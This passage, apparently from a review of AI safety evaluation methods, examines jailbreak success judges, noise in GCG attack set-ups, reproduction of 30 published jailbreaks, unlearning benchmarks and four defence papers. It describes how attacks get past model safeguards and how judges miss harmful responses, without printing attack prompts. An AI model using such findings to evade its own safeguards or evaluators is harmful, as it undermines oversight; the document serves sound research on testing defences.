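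A judge that only resembles the filter would fall somewhere in between, and judges from different developers may still resemble each other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that when all the other judges were wrong about a response, the remaining judge's accuracy was as low as 17%. This is far below chance, so the judges share weaknesses.

Tuning creates the same problem. A developer who adjusts a defence until a particular judge reports fewer successful attacks may have reduced the harm, or may have found a style of harmful response that the judge misses. One attack method in the same audit used a judge's score to guide its search. Human ratings of harmfulness did not clearly rise as the attacks went on, although the sample included only flagged responses, which makes a rise harder to see.

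### Validating a judge for a comparison

Error rates can differ between methods and models, so a comparison needs human labels for each combination. Five defences on three models make 15 combinations, and 100 labels for each would total 1,500. That is a lot of work, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* has more than four times as many labels. If half of the 100 responses are harmful, a false-negative rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 points. That is precise enough to catch a failure like the one with stories, but not a small difference between two defences.

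The labelled responses have to include some that the judge did not flag, because otherwise nobody can tell how many harmful ones it missed. Nguyen and colleagues recommend labelling both a sample of all the responses and the cases on which judges disagree, and stating whether the labellers knew which attack or model had produced each response. The sample of all responses matters because judges that agree may share an error. Researchers also need to compare individual verdicts with the labels, since a judge's ASR can be correct when its false alarms balance its misses.

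Giving a judge more than two labels can show what kind of mistakes it makes. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) used four: refusal, harmful compliance, harmless compliance and incoherent text. Its judge often mistook refusals for compliance but rarely made the opposite mistake, so its ASR was probably too high.

Every judge also has to score the same saved responses. If one judge decides when an attack stops, the attack never produces the later responses that another judge might have counted. In the three-judge comparison, the classifier scored only the response that a separate scoring model picked, while the rubric judge scored all the responses and kept the highest score. This difference in selection may explain part of the gap between those two judges.

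The final score should come from a different judge than the one used to tune the defence or guide the attack, preferably one unrelated to any filter in the defence. People can then label some of the responses that got past the filter, where a weakness shared by the filter and the judge would do the most harm.

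## What published papers test and report

Thaker and colleagues reviewed the 72 papers from 2024 in a public list called Awesome LLM Unlearning. About 82% of them (59 papers) tested forgotten and retained material in separate questions, which misses failures on questions that mix the two. Of the 72 papers, 31% used TOFU or WMDP, and almost half used one of the five most popular benchmarks.

Papers that used those five benchmarks received over 80% of all citations to papers on the list. Some of those citations may be to the papers that introduced the benchmarks, since the TOFU and WMDP papers also came out in 2024. The count is two years old and depends on a single list, whose maintainers may have favoured some kinds of work.

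Relying on a few benchmarks makes results easier to compare, but a flaw in any one of them then affects many results. WMDP's developers warned that testing on it alone could give a false sense of safety, and Thaker and colleagues cite four papers that tested only on WMDP. They also report that most unlearning papers don't state a threat model, but give no figure.

### Where noise enters jailbreak tests

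In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025; ICML 2026), Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues use measurements to examine a typical jailbreak test, from its dataset to its judge. They argue that noise at each stage can make a fair comparison impossible.

Common datasets have only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and some papers use as few as 40 of them. With 75 successes in 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 42% to 58%. Key results in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues would have been inconclusive on public datasets alone, but the team also had large private test sets. Small samples are understandable, because GCG at its default settings runs the model 256,000 times per request. But when each team picks its own subset, later teams have to rerun every baseline, which increases the total compute used across the field.

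The attack's implementation also adds noise. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with small changes to the set-up, each of which a careful researcher might make. The chat template is the fixed text and markers around each message, and the filter removes prompts that a user could not type.

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Meta's template, 16-bit weights, strict filter | 77% |
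| Hugging Face's template instead | 85% |
| Filter from a popular attack library instead | 78% |
| Unusual characters allowed | 73% |
| 8-bit weights instead | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

The researchers report that 8-bit weights have an effect of 14 points, but they compare the 71% with the 85% for a different template. With the same template, the difference is 6 points. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, mishandling one invisible space token lowered the success rate by 28%. A defence paper could easily credit its defence with an improvement of that size when the cause was an unnoticed bug in the attack.

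Most papers generate responses by always taking the most probable token, which gives the same answer to a prompt every time. Chat products usually pick tokens partly at random, so a model that looks safe in such a test can still give a harmful answer once in ten tries.

Beyer and colleagues scored about 5.3 million responses with two popular judges. Attack success rates differed between the judges by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models, even among models derived from Mistral 7B.

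Their main recommendations are:

- Publish a small fixed set for development alongside the full dataset, and base the main claims on the full one. Release new held-out requests regularly, for example every quarter.
- Document the template, numerical precision and filter.
- Compare attacks at equal effort or equal success, and separate attacks that judge many responses from those that judge one.
- Sample several responses under realistic settings, use more than one judge, and check about 100 verdicts by hand for each new method.
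- Report over-refusal with every safety result.

They also present the opposing case that small datasets let university teams test ideas quickly, that judges keep improving, and that machine learning has often advanced with flawed metrics. Small datasets are enough to detect large effects. If an attack succeeds on all of 50 requests, its true success rate is at least about 93%, which is enough to show that the defence has failed. But 50 requests are far too few to rank two defences that let through 5% and 10% of attacks, and many method papers base their claims on differences of about that size.

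### Problems without a clear definition

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025; ICML 2026), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, doubt that more careful testing would be enough. Attacks on image classifiers had a simple definition: they had to cause a wrong label without changing any pixel by more than a fixed amount. A jailbreak, however, can be any text, and "harmful" has no formal definition. If the term "jailbreak" is taken literally, asking a model to repeat a harmful passage the user supplied would count as an attack.

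Unlearning has expanded from removing particular data points to removing knowledge of whole subjects, such as bioweapons. Retraining without the data points removes them exactly, but removing bioweapons knowledge has no exact target because it overlaps with the virology the model should keep. Researchers have also begun to expect unlearning to protect against attackers who can alter the model's weights.

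Rando and colleagues want papers to state whether they aim to show that a real system is vulnerable or to advance scientific understanding. Showing a vulnerability can be valuable even when "harmful" is vaguely defined, but scientific understanding needs narrower problems on which anyone can measure progress, such as jailbreaks limited to a prefix of fixed length. A defence may solve a narrow problem and still fail against attackers who ignore the limit.

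The strongest reply is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be generally true, but they think resistance to the worst attack, as opposed to typical ones, has barely improved. Their argument shows that progress is hard to measure, not that there has been none, so their paper's title overstates it. Anthropic's contests suggest a partial solution, which is to measure how many hours people need to break a system. Testers can do this without defining every possible attack.

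### Thirty attacks reproduced

Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, checked whether published attack success rates can be reproduced. They had AI agents rebuild 30 attacks, 22 with the original code and 8 from the paper alone. They compared each rebuilt attack with one published result, using the same dataset and target model and, where feasible, the same judge. The reproduced rates were on average 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but individual results ranged from 16 points below to 20 above.

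The average is evidence against widespread exaggeration, which would have made most of the reproduced rates lower than the published ones. However, its margin of error is about 3 points, so the published rates could still be slightly exaggerated in general. The procedure also raised the average, because attacks that came out more than 10 points too low got an extra round of repairs, while those that came out too high did not. Without the repairs, the average would have been roughly 1.5 to 2 points below the published figures.

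Reproduced results can match published ones on average even when individual results are far off, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. The rates that Fang and colleagues list put 18 attacks within 5 points of the published result, 6 between 5 and 10 points off, and 6 further off. Errors of this size could easily make two equally strong attacks from different papers look 10 points apart. Some of the error comes from the reproductions. For the 20-point gap, the rebuilt attack had a larger budget than the original because it retried failures more persistently.

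Papers also leave out important details. For five selected attacks, the agents reached an average success rate of 66.5% from the text alone and 86.3% with the original code. The papers reported an average of 77.0%. The selection included attacks with unusually large gaps, so having the code probably helps less in typical cases.

A faithful reproduction repeats the original's mistakes, so if the original judge wrongly counted empty answers as harmful, the reproduction will too. The study also covers only attacks, so it can't show whether published results for defences can be reproduced.

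When Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models with one judge, the attacks on GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 9% of the time on average, but one succeeded 82% of the time. A paper that tests a defence on five or six attacks could easily miss an attack like that.

### Four method papers

Four recent papers show how researchers test new methods, and between them they compare unlearning, safety training and defences that act during generation.

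*JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) uses unlearning as a jailbreak defence. The method repeatedly searches for jailbreaks that work on the current model, identifies the weights responsible for them, and trains those weights towards refusal.

Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, specify only what a model should keep, such as medicine, and make it forget everything else. The training loss is

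λ × (average log-probability of text the model writes itself) + (1 − λ) × (ordinary loss on the retained subject).

The first part pushes the model's predictions towards pure chance, and the second protects the chosen subject.

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) train a model to represent a harmful instruction internally as if it were a harmless one. They apply this method, LIRA, to both jailbreak defence and unlearning. In a stronger version, AdLIRA, they train some layers to find harmful representations that still work and others to block them.

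*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not change the model's weights. It compares how widely the model spreads its attention while answering with how widely it did while processing the prompt. As the spread grows, TERM shrinks or reverses one layer's contribution. This makes it a steering method as well as a jailbreak defence.

| | JPU | Exclusive Unlearning | LIRA | TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
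| Baselines | 3 unlearning, 2 safety training | 3 unlearning, 1 safety training, plain fine-tuning | GradDiff; also Circuit Breakers for jailbreaks and RMU for unlearning | 7 defences that act during generation |
| Who tuned the baselines | Not stated | The researchers, lightly, on matched data | The researchers ran them with LIRA's optimiser | The researchers ran them under matched test settings |
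| Overlap between building and testing | 5 of 6 attack families in the largest test, with different prompts | No attacks used in building | Requests from one dataset, split at random | No training on attacks |
| Adaptive attack | None aimed at JPU | None | Partly: a new search on each defended model | None; left to future work |
| Side effects measured | Over-refusal, chat quality, general ability | Retained subject, general ability | Refusal of harmless requests, general ability, related knowledge | Over-refusal, instruction following, speed |

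### Baselines and overlap

Sasaki and colleagues took the most visible care over baselines. They gave every method that learns from harmful examples the same number of them, 40,000, and the same data on the retained subject. Their own method, Exclusive Unlearning, replaces gibberish with a fixed refusal, and they applied the same replacement to two rival unlearning methods. They tuned the methods less evenly, trying four or five values of λ for Exclusive Unlearning and then listing those two rivals at whichever value it used, though a different value might have suited them better.

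Wang and colleagues tuned JPU on a separate validation set but don't state how they tuned the rival methods. They also report over-refusal rates on XSTest, which has 250 safe questions, so every rate should be a multiple of 0.4%. The rates for JPU and the undefended models are, but nine of the ten for the rival methods are not. Those nine may come from a different set of questions or some form of averaging, in which case they aren't strictly comparable with JPU's.

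None of the four papers includes a plain safety instruction in the prompt as a baseline. This gap is surprising because prompting was hard to beat in the steering benchmarks and takes almost no work to add.

Overlap between training and test data matters most for JPU. Its largest test has about 70,000 prompts from six families of attack, five of which also supplied training material. The training and test prompts were different, but both sets used requests from the same collection of 50. On Llama 2 7B, attacks in this test succeeded 4.4% of the time against JPU and 8.2% against CKU, the best competing method. Results were less consistent for AutoDAN, an attack not used directly in training. JPU did best on Llama 2, but on Llama 3 8B, JPU and CKU were nearly level on one set of requests (5.8% and 6.0%) and CKU did better on the other (9.8% against 11.2%).

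TERM did not learn from any attacks. On each of three main models, its worst result across seven attacks was better than every rival's worst result, which is a stricter measure than the average.

### Attack strength and side effects

LIRA faced the hardest test of the four. Easley and Farquhar searched for new attacks on each defended model instead of reusing old prompts. One attack, PEZ, looks for extra text to add to a request, and human raters judged the responses to it blind. It succeeded 1.5% of the time against AdLIRA on Gemma 2 9B and 22% against Circuit Breakers (called RR in the recovery tests). A second attack directly edited the model's numerical representation of the request, which chat service users cannot do. It succeeded 49% of the time against AdLIRA and 94% against Circuit Breakers. These attacks adapt to the defended model but do not exploit how LIRA works, so they fall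 short of a strict adaptive test.

Easley and Farquhar also checked the questions they used to test unlearning. Gemma 2 9B could answer well over 63% of TOFU's multiple-choice questions without having learned anything about the invented authors, so they removed the questions whose answers could be guessed. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, they judged 20 of a sample of 128 harmless and calculated that ideal unlearning should leave accuracy between 30% and 37%. LIRA scored 37% and RMU about 34%, both within that range, but RMU's written answers often contained nonsense.

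Exclusive Unlearning has the lowest jailbreak success rates and by far the largest side effects. With medicine as the retained subject, only 0.3% of one set of jailbreaks succeeded against OLMo 2 7B, but the model's score on school mathematics fell from 71% to 0.4%. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the method only for specialised products. They also report that fine-tuning on 400 ordinary examples raised the attack success rate of one model to about 40%. They don't compare the method with a filter that blocks every question outside medicine, which would be the natural baseline for such a product.

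Dang and colleagues also reported unfavourable results for their method, TERM. On Llama 3.1 8B, TERM lowered over-refusal from 5.6% to 1.4% and kept 94% of the model's speed, but on Qwen3 14B over-refusal rose from 2.9% to 7.4%. On Qwen3 8B, the share of attacks it stopped rose by less than two percentage points.

### Unlearning against safety training

Comparisons between families show no clear winner. In JPU's largest test on Llama 2, Circuit Breakers let through 11.2% of attacks, between two unlearning methods, CKU (8.2%) and Safe Unlearning (13.5%). On Llama 3, the five defences compared with JPU all let through between 14% and 16%, barely better than the undefended model's 16.4%.

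Sasaki and colleagues make a cleaner comparison because they matched the amount of data. The table shows how often jailbreaks succeeded against DPO, which trains a model to prefer safe answers, and against gradient ascent with a retain loss.

| Model | DPO, medicine retained | Unlearning, medicine retained | DPO, mathematics retained | Unlearning, mathematics retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7% | 21.0% | 16.3% | 0.6% |
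| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.5% | 25.5% | 8.7% | 10.7% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 20.8% | 22.5% | 19.6% | 0.0% |

Safety training did better than unlearning on all three models when the retained data was medicine, but unlearning did much better on two of them when it was mathematics. The weight on forgetting also changed between subjects for OLMo, but not for either Llama model, so changing the retained data alone can apparently reverse the ranking. A paper that tested only one subject could therefore have found either type of method better.
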